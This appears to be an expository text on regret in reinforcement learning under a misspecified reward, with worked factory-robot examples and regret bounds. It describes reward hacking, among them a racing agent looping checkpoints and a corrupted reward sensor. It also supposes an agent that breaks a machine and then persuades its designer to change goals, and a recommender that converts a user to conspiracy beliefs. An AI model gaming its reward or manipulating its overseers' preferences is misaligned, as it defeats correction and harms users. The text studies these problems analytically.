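# Regret against the true reward when the specified reward is wrong

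## Decision processes and the ways a reward function can be wrong

Reinforcement learning is the branch of artificial intelligence that builds agents to make sequences of decisions. A designer writes a reward function, a rule that assigns a number to each situation and action, and an algorithm searches for the behaviour that collects the most reward over time. The algorithm has only this rule to work from, so if the designer leaves something out or enters a wrong number, the agent optimises the mistaken rule just as well as it would have optimised the right one. Researchers measure the resulting loss as regret, which is the value of the best available behaviour minus the value of the agent's behaviour, both calculated under the reward the designer should have written. They use a mathematical model of decision making, the Markov decision process, to study how large regret can grow and whether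 an agent can keep it low without knowing the right reward.

### States, actions and policies

A Markov decision process (MDP) consists of a set of states, a set of actions, a transition function T, a reward function R, a discount factor γ, and either a starting state or a probability distribution over starting states. T(s′ | s, a) is the probability that the next state is s′ after the agent takes action a in state s. The process is called "Markov" because these probabilities depend only on the current state and action, not on earlier ones.

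Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli (2019), in *Conservative Agency*, use the example of a factory robot that breaks expensive equipment because of a mistake in its reward function. In a simplified version, the robot starts at a dock and has to reach a workbench, where it then stays and works. The short route takes one step but passes close to a press, which the robot breaks half the time. The long route takes two steps, through a detour, and never touches the press. No action repairs the press, so four states are enough to describe the problem. They are the dock, the detour, the bench with the press intact and the bench with the press broken.

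A policy is a rule that gives an action, or a probability for each action, in every state. The robot has a real choice only at the dock, so the possible policies are two deterministic ones, "short" and "long", and mixtures of the two.

### Value and discounting

The value of a policy π from state s is the total reward it can expect to collect, with later rewards counting for less:

V(π, s) = E[ R(s₀, a₀) + γ R(s₁, a₁) + γ² R(s₂, a₂) + … ], starting from s₀ = s

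Murphy (2024), in *Reinforcement Learning*, gives two reasons for using a discount factor γ. First, if γ is below 1 and rewards are bounded, the discounted sum of rewards stays finite even if the process never ends. Second, discounting favours earlier rewards: at γ = 0.99, a reward of 1 is worth 0.86 after 15 steps and 0.84 after 17. γ can also be interpreted as the probability that the interaction continues at each step, so that it stops with probability 1 − γ.

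Suppose the designer gives the robot a reward of 1 for every step at the bench and 0 elsewhere, and sets γ = 0.9. Staying at the bench forever is worth 1 + 0.9 + 0.81 + … = 10. The short route delays this by one step, so it is worth 9, and the long route delays it by two, so it is worth 8.1.

The Q-function gives the value of taking one particular action first and following the policy afterwards:

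Q(π, s, a) = R(s, a) + γ Σ T(s′ | s, a) V(π, s′), summed over next states s′

The attainable value of a state under a given reward function is the highest value any policy can achieve from that state. An optimal policy achieves the attainable value from every state, and a finite MDP with γ below 1 always has a deterministic optimal policy. Under the designer's reward, Q at the dock is 9 for the short route and 8.1 for the long one, so the optimal policy is "short", by a margin of 0.9.

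### Occupancy, and value as a dot product

A policy's value mixes two things, where the policy takes the agent and what reward the agent finds there. Many proofs in this field begin by pulling them apart. The discounted occupancy of a state and action under a policy adds up, over all time steps, the probability that the agent is in that state taking that action, with later steps discounted:

η(s, a) = Σ γᵗ Pr(sₜ = s, aₜ = a), summed over t = 0, 1, 2, …

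On the short route, the robot is at the dock at time 0, which gives the dock an occupancy of 1. From time 1 onwards it is at the bench, with an even chance that the press is broken, so each of the two bench states has an occupancy of half of 0.9 + 0.81 + … = 9, or 4.5. *Correlated Proxies* (2024) notes that state occupancies are enough when the reward depends only on the state, as it does here. The last row of the table is a second reward function, explained below.

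| | Dock | Detour | Bench, press intact | Bench, press broken |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Occupancy, short route | 1 | 0 | 4.5 | 4.5 |
| Occupancy, long route | 1 | 0.9 | 8.1 | 0 |
| Reward the designer wrote | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Reward the designer should have written | 0 | 0 | 1 | −1 |

Both occupancy rows add up to 10, which is 1/(1 − γ), because the robot is always somewhere.

The link to value takes three steps. The expected reward at time t is the sum, over all states and actions, of the probability of being there at time t multiplied by R(s, a). The value is the sum of these expected rewards over time, each multiplied by γᵗ. Since R(s, a) does not change with t, it comes out of the sum over time, and what stays behind is exactly η(s, a). Hence

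V = Σ R(s, a) η(s, a) = R · η

Value is the dot product of a list of rewards and a list of occupancies. For the short route under the designer's reward, this gives 4.5 + 4.5 = 9, as before.

It follows that the gap in value between two policies under one reward is R · (η₁ − η₂), which is how Amin, Jiang and Singh (2017) write an agent's loss in *Repeated Inverse Reinforcement Learning*. The gap in value between two rewards R₁ and R₂ under one policy is (R₁ − R₂) · η, so an error in a state's reward matters only in proportion to the discounted time the policy spends there. The occupancies of all possible policies form a convex polytope, a flat-sided solid in many dimensions. *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning* (Karwowski, Bai and colleagues, 2023) describes it as the convex hull of the deterministic policies' occupancies. For example, a robot that tosses a fair coin at the dock has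 occupancies halfway between the two rows of the table. Finding an optimal policy then means maximising a linear function over the polytope, which is a linear program. To recover a policy from its occupancies, Regan and Boutilier (2012), in *Regret-based Reward Elicitation for Markov Decision Processes*, divide η(s, a) by the total occupancy of s, which gives the probability of action a in s. This doesn't work for states the policy never visits, but the choice of action there doesn't affect the value from the start.

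Conventions differ between papers. Amin and colleagues start counting reward after the first transition. They also multiply occupancies and values by 1 − γ, so that occupancies sum to 1 and values stay on the scale of a single step's reward. Because of this scaling, two equivalent bounds can differ by a factor of 1/(1 − γ), here 10.

### The true reward and the proxy

Suppose the rest of the factory depends on the press and loses 2 units of value for each step the press is broken. The designer should have given the robot 1 − 2 = −1 for each step at the bench with the press broken. This corrected function is the true reward, written R*, which the designer would have given had the specification been correct. The function the robot received is the proxy reward. The short route is worth 4.5 − 4.5 = 0 under R*, and the long route is still worth 8.1. The robot takes the short route because it earns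 0.9 more proxy reward than the long one, and loses 8.1 of true reward as a result.

A proxy reward can contain wrong numbers and still do no harm. Hatgis-Kessell, Bhamidipaty and Brunskill (2025), in *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking*, count a reward as misspecified in an environment only if its optimal policy gets less true reward than the best policy could. Suppose the designer sets a penalty of c per step for a broken press. The short route is worth 9 − 4.5c, and it beats the long route only while c is below 0.2. A designer who sets c to 0.5, a quarter of the true penalty, still gets the right behaviour, which is to take the long route.

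A penalty of 0.5 happens to be enough on this factory floor, but it may not be if the press is moved or the detour is longer. Amin and colleagues prove that two reward functions on states lead to the same optimal policies in every environment, whatever task reward is added to both, only if they differ by a constant.

For this reason, directly comparing reward numbers is a poor guide to harm. *When Errors Can Be Beneficial* (2026), on training language models, criticises standard measures such as mean squared error for treating every deviation from the true reward as harmful. In its analysis, the effect of an error depends on the starting policy and the learning algorithm as well as on the proxy. *Uncertainty-Aware Reward Discounting for Mitigating Reward Hacking* (2026) partly addresses this problem by averaging the size of the error over the states and actions a policy visits. With discounted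 visits scaled to sum to 1, that average is 0.9 for the short route and zero for the long one, which never reaches the state where the two rewards differ. Unlike regret, this average doesn't compare the true reward a policy earns with what a better policy would have earned.

### Where the errors come from

The robot's designer forgot the press, and similar omissions are common in the literature. In *Inverse Reward Design* (Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues, 2017), an engineer writes a reward for a robot that should reach a target quickly and keep off the grass, but never thinks of lava. The robot meets lava after deployment and drives through it. *Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) presents a general model of omission in which the designer cares about L attributes of the world but the proxy includes only J of them, with J smaller than L. Its example is a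 content feed whose designer values advertising revenue, engagement quality, diversity and community well-being, but puts only the first two in the proxy. All four draw on the same limited attention and screen space, so increasing the first two eventually reduces the others. Total utility rises at first and then falls below its starting level.

Other designers include everything that matters but get the weights wrong. Regan and Boutilier point out that a reward function requires precise numbers for the strength of preferences over all states and actions, and that people find it very hard to supply them. A third kind of error is to measure the right thing badly. Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt (2022), in *The Effects of Reward Misspecification*, trained agents to steer cars merging onto a highway, using average velocity as a proxy for average commute time. Small models merged, but larger ones stopped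 their cars on the ramp, which kept traffic on the main road fast but left the ramp passengers stuck. A city that monitors only its highways, because putting sensors everywhere costs too much, makes a related mistake and pushes congestion onto side streets.

Pan and colleagues built nine flawed proxies in four simulated environments, and five of them led to a drop in true reward. Those five were one of the four proxies with wrong weights, three of the four that used a different measure or left out a cost, and the only one that monitored too small an area. Nine hand-made cases cannot settle which kind of error is worse in general, but they fit the press calculation, where a roughly right weight was enough and a missing one was not.

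Designers also misjudge what a reward will lead to. Regan and Boutilier warn that people confuse immediate reward with long-term value, since a state can seem good only because it leads to other good states. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues mention a racing agent that loops through checkpoints collecting points and never finishes, which looks like a case of this confusion. *Expectation Alignment* (2024) adds that designers can hold false beliefs about the agent itself. If the factory designer thought the robot was narrow enough to clear the press, the proxy would have been a sensible reward had that belief been true.

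Learning the reward from data avoids having to write it down but introduces other errors. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, a common way of training language models, people compare pieces of behaviour and an algorithm fits a reward function to their choices. Karwowski and colleagues list three difficulties: the right data can be hard to collect, the data is hard to interpret correctly, and optimisation leads the agent into situations the data didn't cover. Suppose the factory learned its reward from workers' judgements of video clips, all filmed on the long route. No clip shows a broken press, so the fitted reward for that state is an extrapolation. If that reward is too high, the optimal policy will steer the agent into that state.

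### Two ways to express uncertainty about the true reward

Designers who accept that the proxy may be wrong can treat the true reward as unknown. One way is to define a reward set, which contains all the reward functions that remain possible, without ranking them. Regan and Boutilier describe such a set by linear constraints, such as upper and lower limits on the reward of each state and action. The limits can come from an expert, answers to questions or observed behaviour.

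The other way to represent uncertainty about the reward is a probability distribution over reward functions. If the agent learns nothing more about the reward while it acts, the expected value of a policy is the dot product of the mean reward function and the policy's occupancy. Maximising expected reward is then the same as planning with the mean reward, as *Simplifying Reward Design through Divide-and-Conquer* (2018) observes.

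A probability distribution over reward functions and a set of them can lead to different choices. Suppose the robot has two candidate reward functions, one with no penalty for a broken press and one with a penalty of 2. If the second has probability q, the mean penalty is 2q, and the short route has the higher expected value whenever q is below 0.1. A robot maximizing expected value would therefore take the short route despite a 5% chance that the press matters. A guarantee over the set of both candidates has to hold for the second one however unlikely it seems, which makes the guarantee safer but means it can be needlessly cautious.

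The probabilities also have to come from somewhere. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues get them by treating the proxy as evidence. They assume that a designer tests the reward in some training environment and is more likely to choose a proxy the better it works there:

Pr(proxy | true reward) ∝ exp(β × expected true reward, in the training environment, of the behaviour the proxy produces)

Here β stands for the designer's skill. Bayes' rule inverts this model to give a distribution over true rewards. If the designer tested the robot in a practice bay without a press, both candidate rewards fit the test equally well, so the odds between them stay at their prior value. The method shows that the test leaves open which reward is true, but the answer at the dock still depends on the prior, and Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues note that people find such priors hard to supply.

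Using a set of possible reward functions requires weaker assumptions, but Amin and colleagues still assume that their set contains the true reward. If it doesn't, a guarantee over the set need not hold for the true reward. Turner and colleagues, in *Conservative Agency*, do not assume that designers can specify a reasonable set at all.

### Sequences and single choices

A wrong reward function matters less in a bandit problem, where actions earn reward but never change the state. A designer who notices a mistake can correct the reward, and the agent starts the next round with every option it had before. In an MDP, the first round may already have removed those options. Suppose the designer replaces the proxy with R* as soon as the robot arrives at the bench. The attainable value from there is 10 if the press survived but −10 if it broke, because the press stays broken under every policy.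 Turner and colleagues describe specification as a game played over many rounds, in which the designer gives a reward, the agent acts on it and the designer corrects it. They call a correction futile when the agent has already made the correct objective unreachable. If the press broke, correcting the reward was futile after one step, even though the proxy was wrong about only one state.

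## Regret measured against the true reward

Under R*, the short route past the press earned nothing and the long route would have earned 8.1. The robot's regret is the difference, 8.1. For a policy π that starts in state s,

Regret(π, s) = max V(π′, s) − V(π, s)

where the maximum runs over all policies π′ and both values use R*. Regan and Boutilier write the same quantity with occupancies, as the maximum of R* · g − R* · f, where f belongs to the policy the agent follows and g ranges over all policies. Regret is never negative, and it is zero exactly when no other policy does better from the same start. A policy can make bad choices in some states and still have no regret, as long as it never reaches those states.

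Cumulative regret is the total loss over a repeated interaction. *Thompson Sampling is Asymptotically Optimal in General Environments* (Leike, Lattimore and colleagues, 2016) defines it over m rounds as the highest expected total undiscounted reward any policy could have earned, minus the agent's expected total. If regret grows more slowly than m, the average loss per round shrinks towards zero. Researchers call such regret sublinear and take it as the sign that an agent can learn the problem.

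### A factory with three possible objectives

In a second factory example, a robot works for ten rounds. In round one it delivers parts, either by a shortcut that earns a reward of 1 but permanently breaks a machine, or by a detour that earns 0.9 and leaves the machine intact. The designer then reveals one of three objectives for the other nine rounds. Objectives A and B each reward making a different product that the robot can make only on the machine, so it can earn 1 per round if the machine works and 0 if it doesn't. Objective C rewards sweeping the floor, which earns 1 per round either way. The round-one rewards are the same under all three objectives, and from round two onwards the robot maximizes its reward under the revealed objective.

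| True objective | Total after shortcut | Total after detour | Regret of shortcut | Regret of detour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 9.9 | 8.9 | 0 |
| B | 1 | 9.9 | 8.9 | 0 |
| C | 10 | 9.9 | 0 | 0.1 |

If the game lasts T rounds instead of ten, the shortcut's regret under A is T − 1.1, which grows linearly with T, while the detour's regret under C stays at 0.1.

### Regret under the proxy, online regret and Bayesian regret

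In round one the robot has only the delivery payment as a proxy for the true reward. Under that proxy the shortcut has zero regret and the detour has 0.1, the reverse of the ranking under A and B. Proxy regret measures how well an algorithm has optimised the reward it received, and lowering it can raise or lower true regret. *Fidelity Regret* (Flynn, 2026) shows both effects in the design of genetic circuits, where a simulator that needs little compute stands in for more detailed models. Language models proposed designs, and the search kept the ones that the simulator scored highest. For one circuit, Flynn scored the same selections against two references, on a scale from 0 for the best design to 1 for the worst. As the search became more intensive, regret for the burden on the host cell's growth rose from 0.558 to 0.674, while regret for the separation between the circuit's on and off signals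 fell from 0.313 to 0.199. The design that the simulator scored highest was the best possible on signal separation but a poor one on growth burden. Both references are models that Flynn assembled from measurements of single gates, so they only approximate a true reward.

In ordinary online learning, the agent sees a reward or a loss after each choice, and regret measures how much worse it does while learning which choices are good. For a bandit problem with K actions, worst-case regret over T rounds grows at least in proportion to √(KT), and good algorithms come close to that rate because they observe the reward or loss that regret is measured in. The factory robot receives the specified reward of 1 for taking the shortcut, but this doesn't reveal what the machine would have been worth under A. Regan and Boutilier call the observability of reward "a convenient fiction".

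Bayesian regret averages true regret over a prior, weighting the regret in each possible state of the world by that state's probability (Halpern and Leung, 2015, *Minimizing Regret in Dynamic Decision Problems*). Minimax regret instead takes the worst case over the reward set. If A, B and C are equally likely, the shortcut has a Bayesian regret of 5.93 and the detour 0.03. The policy with the lowest Bayesian regret also has the highest expected value, because the best attainable total under each objective doesn't depend on what the robot does. As with the press, the choice depends on the prior: a robot that is 99% sure of C takes the shortcut, which has a Bayesian regret of 0.089 against 0.099 for the detour, but still has a regret of 8.9 if A is true.

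Bayesian agents may also accept a small loss forever. Leike and colleagues describe a bandit problem in which one known arm gives a reward of 1 − ε, one unknown arm among n others gives 1, and the rest give 0. With discounting and a small enough ε, the policy with the highest expected value always pulls the known arm, so its regret grows by ε every round. Thompson sampling, which draws one hypothesis at random according to its current probability and acts as if it were true, tries about n/2 arms before it finds the best one. Over the first n rounds, its regret is about n/2, compared with εn for the policy that always pulls the known arm, but after that its regret stops growing.

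### Where the comparator starts

An agent's regret is calculated against a comparator, which is a policy together with its starting state. Suppose the true objective is A and the robot has taken the shortcut. From round two, the attainable value is 0 because no policy can make the product without the machine. The robot also earns 0, so its regret is 0 in each of the nine remaining rounds. If regret is instead measured from the start of round one, it is 8.9.

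Leike and colleagues find the same problem in asymptotic optimality, a standard that compares an agent with the best policy available from its current history. Once an agent falls into a trap, all its actions are equally bad and therefore all optimal, so it meets the standard. They warn that the standard gives agents no incentive to avoid traps.

*Online Bandit Learning against an Adaptive Adversary* (Arora, Dekel and Tewari, 2012) shows that standard regret can be badly misleading in a repeated game where the opponent reacts to the agent's past actions. Standard regret compares each action with an alternative in the same round but keeps the earlier history fixed. In the paper's proof, the opponent picks an action that the agent has probability p of choosing in the first round. If the agent chooses it, the loss in every later round is 1 whatever the agent does. Otherwise, the loss in every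 round is 0. The agent's expected loss over T rounds is about pT, yet its standard regret is zero because changing its action in any single round would not have reduced that round's loss. Arora and colleagues propose policy regret, which replays the whole game under the alternative and includes the reactions it would have provoked. In this game, policy regret is also about pT.

The factory under A works the same way. Measured round by round, the robot has zero regret, because the shortcut gives more reward than the detour in round one and no action gives any reward afterwards. Replaying the game with the detour gives 8.9. *Policy Regret in Repeated Games* (2018) proves that some opponents allow sublinear standard regret with linear policy regret, and others allow the reverse. *Minimax-Optimal Policy Regret in Partially Observable Markov Games* (2026) defines the comparator as the best fixed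 policy, evaluated against the responses that policy would have induced. This definition also suits a designer who corrects an agent, because the corrections depend on what the agent did.

A round-by-round calculation can still reach 8.9 if it counts the future value lost through each action. Under A, the highest attainable total at the start is 9.9, but taking the shortcut in round one lowers it to 1, so the calculation assigns the whole difference of 8.9 to that round.

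Some philosophers and economists object to counting lost options. Halpern and Leung describe this consequentialist position, which holds that caring about forgone opportunities is irrational because only the remaining ones can still be chosen. If the robot knows the true reward, counting lost options doesn't change what it should do next, because they add the same amount to the regret of every remaining plan. If the reward is still unknown, that amount can differ between candidate rewards, so counting lost options can change which plan has the smallest worst-case regret. In Halpern and Leung's example, a student who minimises regret keeps postponing study for an exam if she ignores lost options, but not if she counts them. They prove that counting lost options prevents such reversals of plan when no new information arrives. When information does arrive, as when a designer corrects a reward,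 counting them is necessary but not sufficient to prevent reversals.

An evaluation of the whole game has to start at the beginning, whatever an agent should consider when it chooses. Turner and colleagues aim for low regret for the correctly specified reward over the course of the specification game. If the comparator started in the wrecked factory, the robot would count as a success from round two onwards.

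### Which changes of reward matter

Many different reward functions lead to the same optimal policies. Multiplying every reward by a positive number is the simplest such change. Another is potential shaping, which assigns a number Φ(s) to every state and adds the discounted change in that number to each step's reward:

R₂(s, a, s′) = R₁(s, a, s′) + γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

Over a whole history the added terms are γΦ(s₁) − Φ(s₀) + γ²Φ(s₂) − γΦ(s₁) + …, and everything cancels except −Φ(s₀). Every policy from the same start gains or loses the same amount, so regret doesn't change. Regret also stays the same if a designer moves reward between the possible outcomes of an action without changing the expected reward. For example, the short route breaks the press half the time, so adding 2 to the reward when the press survives and subtracting 2 when it breaks leaves the average unchanged.

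Skalse, Motwani and colleagues (2023) state in *STARC* that two rewards order all policies the same way in a given environment if and only if some combination of these three changes turns one reward into the other. Amin and colleagues' condition is stricter, allowing only a constant shift, because the added task reward rules out rescaling.

Keeping only the optimal policies the same is a weaker requirement. *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2022) gives the exact condition. There must be a function Ψ on states such that, for every state and action, the expected value of R₂(s, a, s′) + γΨ(s′) is at most Ψ(s), with equality exactly for the actions that are optimal under R₁. In effect, Ψ(s) is the highest value attainable from s under R₂. This condition allows large changes to the rewards of suboptimal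 actions. If the shortcut's reward under A drops from 1 to −100, the detour is still optimal, but the shortcut's regret rises from 8.9 to 109.9. Two rewards with the same optimal policies can therefore give very different regrets for the same suboptimal policy.

The units of a reward don't affect the choice between policies under that reward alone, but a worst case or an average of regret over several rewards needs a common scale. *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (2022) points out that a policy with a regret of 1 under R has a regret of 10 under 10R, although the optimal policies are the same. Suppose the designer writes A and B in dollars but C in cents, so that every payment under C is 100 times larger. The detour's regret under C becomes 10, which raises its worst case above the shortcut's 8.9. A robot that minimises worst-case regret would then switch to the shortcut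 because the units changed.

Behaviour alone doesn't determine the scale of the true reward, since optimal behaviour is the same for R and 10R. Noisy behaviour reveals more about scale, because people make fewer mistakes when more is at stake. *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) uses a standard model of this noise, in which better actions are exponentially more likely. It proves that, if the noise level is known, behaviour determines the reward up to potential shaping and moving reward between outcomes, which fixes the scale. If the noise level is unknown, the scale is still undetermined, because doubling a person's rewards and halving how sensitive their choices are to reward leaves their behaviour unchanged.

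The thesis *On Avoiding Power-Seeking* proposes proportional regret, the share of attainable value that a policy loses:

(best value − policy's value) / (best value − worst value)

If the factory robot can also idle in later rounds and earn nothing, its worst total under any of the three objectives is 0.9. The shortcut then has a proportional regret of 0.99 under A and B, and the detour has a proportional regret of 0.01 under C. These values are the same whether the reward is measured in dollars or cents.

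This removes the units but gives every objective's full range the same weight, even if one objective matters far more than another. It can also make small losses look large. In one of Flynn's cases, the choice made using the low-compute simulator lost 87% of the available range in a circuit's response kinetics, but the absolute loss was only 0.085 on a log10 scale, a factor of about 1.2. The designer has to judge how much each objective matters relative to the others.

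### Whether there is one true reward

The definition of R* assumes that the designer has a single correct reward in mind and that it stays fixed while the agent acts. This is reasonable for the forgotten press, because the designer wanted a working press all along and correcting the proxy only tells the agent this. But people also change their minds, and an agent can influence how they change.

Suppose the designer wants A. The robot breaks the machine and then persuades the designer that clean floors were the better goal. The shortcut has a regret of 8.9 under the designer's original preferences and none under the final ones. Training a robot to minimise regret against whatever the designer ends up wanting would reward the persuasion.

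Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, extend the MDP to cover such cases. In their model, the agent's actions can change the state of the world and the person's "cognitive state", which includes preferences, beliefs and emotions. Each cognitive state has its own reward function. They call a problem normatively ambiguous if no policy is optimal under every reward function the person could come to have.

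In Carroll and colleagues' main example, a system can show a user named Bob conspiracy theories, which would turn him into a believer. Bob now would want the system never to show them, but as a believer he would want it to show them always. Regret is well defined under either set of preferences, but zero regret under one means positive regret under the other. Recommender systems that learn from clicks roughly score each step by the user's preferences at that moment. On that measure, the first conspiracy theory scores −100 and each later one scores +100, so converting Bob is optimal for any horizon longer than two steps. Carroll and colleagues add that the influence can seem welcome in a different story with the same numbers, so the mathematics alone may not identify the right reward.

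They compare eight ways of deciding whose evaluation counts.

| Preferences that score the outcome | Main weakness |
|---|---|
| Those the person has at each moment | Rewards making people easier to satisfy |
| Those at the end | Ignores earlier objections, so any influence that ends in approval succeeds |
| Those at the start | Can lock in early preferences or leave the person unhappy later |
| Those the person would have had without the agent | Gives up on improving preferences beyond their natural course |
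| Those at each moment, with no influence on preferences allowed | Often permits little beyond inaction |
| Those at each moment, looking only one step ahead | Can still favour clickbait, and makes the system less capable |
| One privileged set | Somebody has to choose it |
| All reachable ones, each of which must find the policy at least as good as inaction | Often permits only inaction |

The simplest reply is to choose one row and fix it. Once the designer has decided how to score a whole history, including the changes in the person, the problem becomes an ordinary MDP, perhaps with the history added to the state, and the same definition of regret applies. But the choice can still lead to a bad outcome. Carroll and colleagues adapt a case from the philosopher Derek Parfit in which Derek's greatest ambition is to be a poet, although he would hate living as one. An assistant that pushes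 him into poetry and keeps him there has zero regret by his initial preferences, yet he is unhappy at every step afterwards.

Shortening the agent's planning horizon avoids some influence, because slow persuasion no longer increases reward within that horizon. It doesn't help with clickbait, which works in one step, while the resulting loss of trust only appears over longer horizons.

The approach in the last row of the table is more cautious and resembles a guarantee over a reward set, with each version of the person as a candidate. For Bob, it permits only inaction. In the factory, one of A, B and C is true and the designer will say which. Bob's case differs because the system may have shaped any later message from him, so no such message can settle which Bob should count.

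*Constructive Alignment* (2026) instead proposes caps on how far a system may shift someone's preferences in total and how fast. The baseline depends on the setting. For a teaching system, it might be the influence of a human tutor. Such caps would keep the candidates for R* closer together, but even a small shift can matter a great deal when the stakes are high. Another option is to follow legitimate changes in preferences and ignore the rest, which requires telling them apart. In *Moral Change or Noise?* (2025), some participants relied on fewer features of the cases they judged in later sessions. An AI system should follow their later judgements if they had settled on what mattered to them, but their earlier ones if they had stopped considering all the information.

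Carroll and colleagues built small examples to prove that each objective can fail, so their results don't show how often each would fail in practice. Fixing R* before round one is a reasonable simplification for a factory robot that only needs to be told which product to make. It is much less reasonable for a chatbot or a recommender system, because the interactions it uses to learn what users want can also change what they want.

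## How much regret a single flawed reward can cause

The robot lost all 8.1 units it could have earned under R* when the specified reward omitted the press, but it lost nothing when the penalty was a quarter of its true size. A designer who suspects a mistake wants to know, before the agent acts, how bad the result could be. If the designer can bound the error in every state, regret has a simple bound. A bound on only the average error, or on the number of wrong states, guarantees much less.

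### A bound from the largest error

Suppose the proxy and the true reward R* differ by at most e for every state and action. Because occupancies sum to 1/(1 − γ), any policy's value under the proxy is within e/(1 − γ) of its value under R*. *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* extends this bound to any norm on rewards, with a constant in place of 1/(1 − γ).

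Let π* be the best policy under R* and π̂ the best policy under the proxy, and write V* and V̂ for values under the two rewards. A short proof in *Offline Policy Evaluation and Optimization under Confounding* (2022) splits the regret of π̂ into three parts:

V*(π*) − V*(π̂) = [V*(π*) − V̂(π*)] + [V̂(π*) − V̂(π̂)] + [V̂(π̂) − V*(π̂)]

The first and last brackets each compare the two rewards on a single policy, so neither exceeds e/(1 − γ). The middle bracket is zero or negative, because π̂ is the best policy under the proxy. Hence

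Regret ≤ 2e / (1 − γ)

If rewards lie between 0 and 1 and γ = 0.99, discounted totals lie between 0 and 100. If the proxy reward is never off by more than 0.01, an agent that maximizes it has regret of at most 2. If the agent falls short of the best proxy value by d, its regret is at most 2 + d.

No bound smaller than 2e/(1 − γ) holds in general. Suppose a single state has two actions, and the true reward for one is 2e higher per step than for the other. If the proxy reward is e too low for the better action and e too high for the worse one, the two actions have equal proxy reward. An agent that optimises this proxy may choose the worse action every time, and its regret is then exactly 2e/(1 − γ).

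The bound is less useful when reward is scarce. A task that gives a reward of 1 once and nothing afterwards has an attainable value of at most 1, so a bound of 2 allows the agent to lose all of it. The bound is also of little use when the error is large. The forgotten press made the proxy wrong by 2 in one state, which gives a bound of 40 at γ = 0.9, although the best and worst conceivable totals differ by only 20.

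### Why a small average error is not enough

Designers rarely know the largest error in the reward they specify. They can usually estimate its average error on some set of data, but regret can be very large even when that average is very small.

Suppose a robot starts at a dock and moves in one step to either a workbench or a storeroom, where it stays. Under R*, the reward per step is 0.9 at the workbench and 0 at the dock and in the storeroom. A learned proxy matches R* except that it gives the storeroom a reward of 1. The storeroom makes up one in 10,000 steps of the data, so the average error is 0.0001. At γ = 0.99, the proxy-optimal policy goes to the storeroom and gets a true return of 0, so its regret is the return it would have gotten at the workbench, 0.9 × 99 = 89.1. If the largest error had been 0.0001, regret could not have exceeded 0.02.

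Testing the proxy on fresh data would probably not reveal the problem. A test set of 1,000 independently sampled steps has about a 90% chance of containing no steps in the storeroom, in which case the measured error is zero. As with the video clips that never showed a broken press, the error leads the robot towards the state that the data hardly covers.

Gleave, Dennis and colleagues (2020), in *Quantifying Differences in Reward Functions*, give a bound that includes this mismatch:

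Regret ≤ (2K / (1 − γ)) × average absolute error on the data

K measures how well the data covers the agent's behaviour. At every time step, neither the policy that is optimal for the true reward nor the one that is optimal for the proxy may make any transition more than K times as often as it occurs in the data. In the example, K is at least 10,000, which gives a regret bound of at least 200 on a scale of 100. Designers cannot easily calculate K in advance because it depends on the policy that the proxy will produce. Gleave and colleagues recommend using data with broad coverage of all plausible transitions.

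If the data cover every state-action pair, a low enough average error guarantees low regret. When each pair makes up at least a share p of the data, an average error of a means the largest error is at most a/p, so regret is at most 2a/(p(1 − γ)). With p = 0.0001 and γ = 0.99, keeping regret below 2 requires an average error below one in a million. The requirement gets stricter as the number of states grows, because each state's share of the data shrinks.

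In *The Perils of Optimizing Learned Reward Functions*, Fluri, Lang and colleagues (2024) prove that a sufficiently low expected error in the learned reward guarantees low worst-case regret. They also prove that for any fixed expected error, some realistic data distributions allow high regret. They show that similar problems persist when training penalises a policy for moving away from a reference policy, as is common in reinforcement learning from human feedback.

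The storeroom example shows how such a penalty can fail. Suppose the reference policy chooses the storeroom once in 10,000 times, and the penalty is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a standard measure of how far one probability distribution is from another. The proxy reward is 99 for the storeroom and 89.1 for the workbench, a difference of 9.9. With a penalty weight of 1, the best penalised policy multiplies the odds of choosing the storeroom by e^9.9, or about 20,000. The robot now goes there two times in three, and its regret is about 59. A heavier penalty would prevent this but would also stop the robot from finding a storeroom that really was better.

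Measures of average error also count harmless differences. For example, adding 1 to every reward produces an error of 1 but no regret. Gleave and colleagues remove potential shaping and differences of scale before comparing two rewards, and derive a regret bound for the resulting distance, EPIC. The bound applies even to environments the designer has never seen, as long as the data covers what the policies do there. They also point out that no distance can give a lower bound on regret in every environment. If the next state is random whatever the agent does, all policies are equally good and even a terrible proxy causes no regret.

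Skalse and colleagues fix the environment and derive both upper and lower bounds on regret. Their STARC distances also ignore reward that a designer moves between the possible outcomes of one action. A small STARC distance guarantees that switching to any policy the proxy prefers loses only a small share of the gap in true reward between the best and worst policies, while a large distance guarantees that some such switch loses a large share. Across 49,152 pairs of rewards in random environments with 32 states, one of these distances had a correlation of 0.856 with regret, against 0.778 for EPIC. Calculating either distance requires the true reward or a good substitute, which Gleave and colleagues note is rarely available outside benchmarks.

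### When the reward can be wrong anywhere

Everitt, Krakovna and colleagues (2017), in *Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel*, reject the assumption that the error is small everywhere, because all their motivating examples violate it. In one example, shower water makes a household robot's reward sensor fail and report the maximum reward when the true reward is low, so the error is close to the largest possible.

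In their model, each state has a true reward between 0 and 1, and a corruption function turns it into the reward the agent observes. The agent knows only that it faces some environment μ from a class M, where each μ specifies the transitions, the true reward and the corruption function. Worst-case regret over t steps is

Regret(M, π, t) = max over μ in M of [ max G(μ, π′, t) − G(μ, π, t) ]

where G is the expected total of true reward, without discounting, and the inner maximum runs over all policies π′. The comparator therefore knows which environment it is in.

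Everitt and colleagues prove a "no free lunch" theorem. If the class of possible environments M includes every true reward function and every corruption function, the worst-case regret of any policy is at least half that of the worst possible policy. The proof pairs each environment with a mirror image, in which a state worth r is worth 1 − r and a different corruption function produces the same observations. The agent cannot tell the two apart, so it behaves the same way in both, and its total true rewards over t steps in the two environments add up to t. If the best and worst possible totals in the original are B and W, the best total in the mirror image is t − W. An agent that earns G in the original has regret B − G there and (t − W) − (t − G) = G − W in the mirror image. These regrets add up to B − W, so at least one of them is half of B − W or more.

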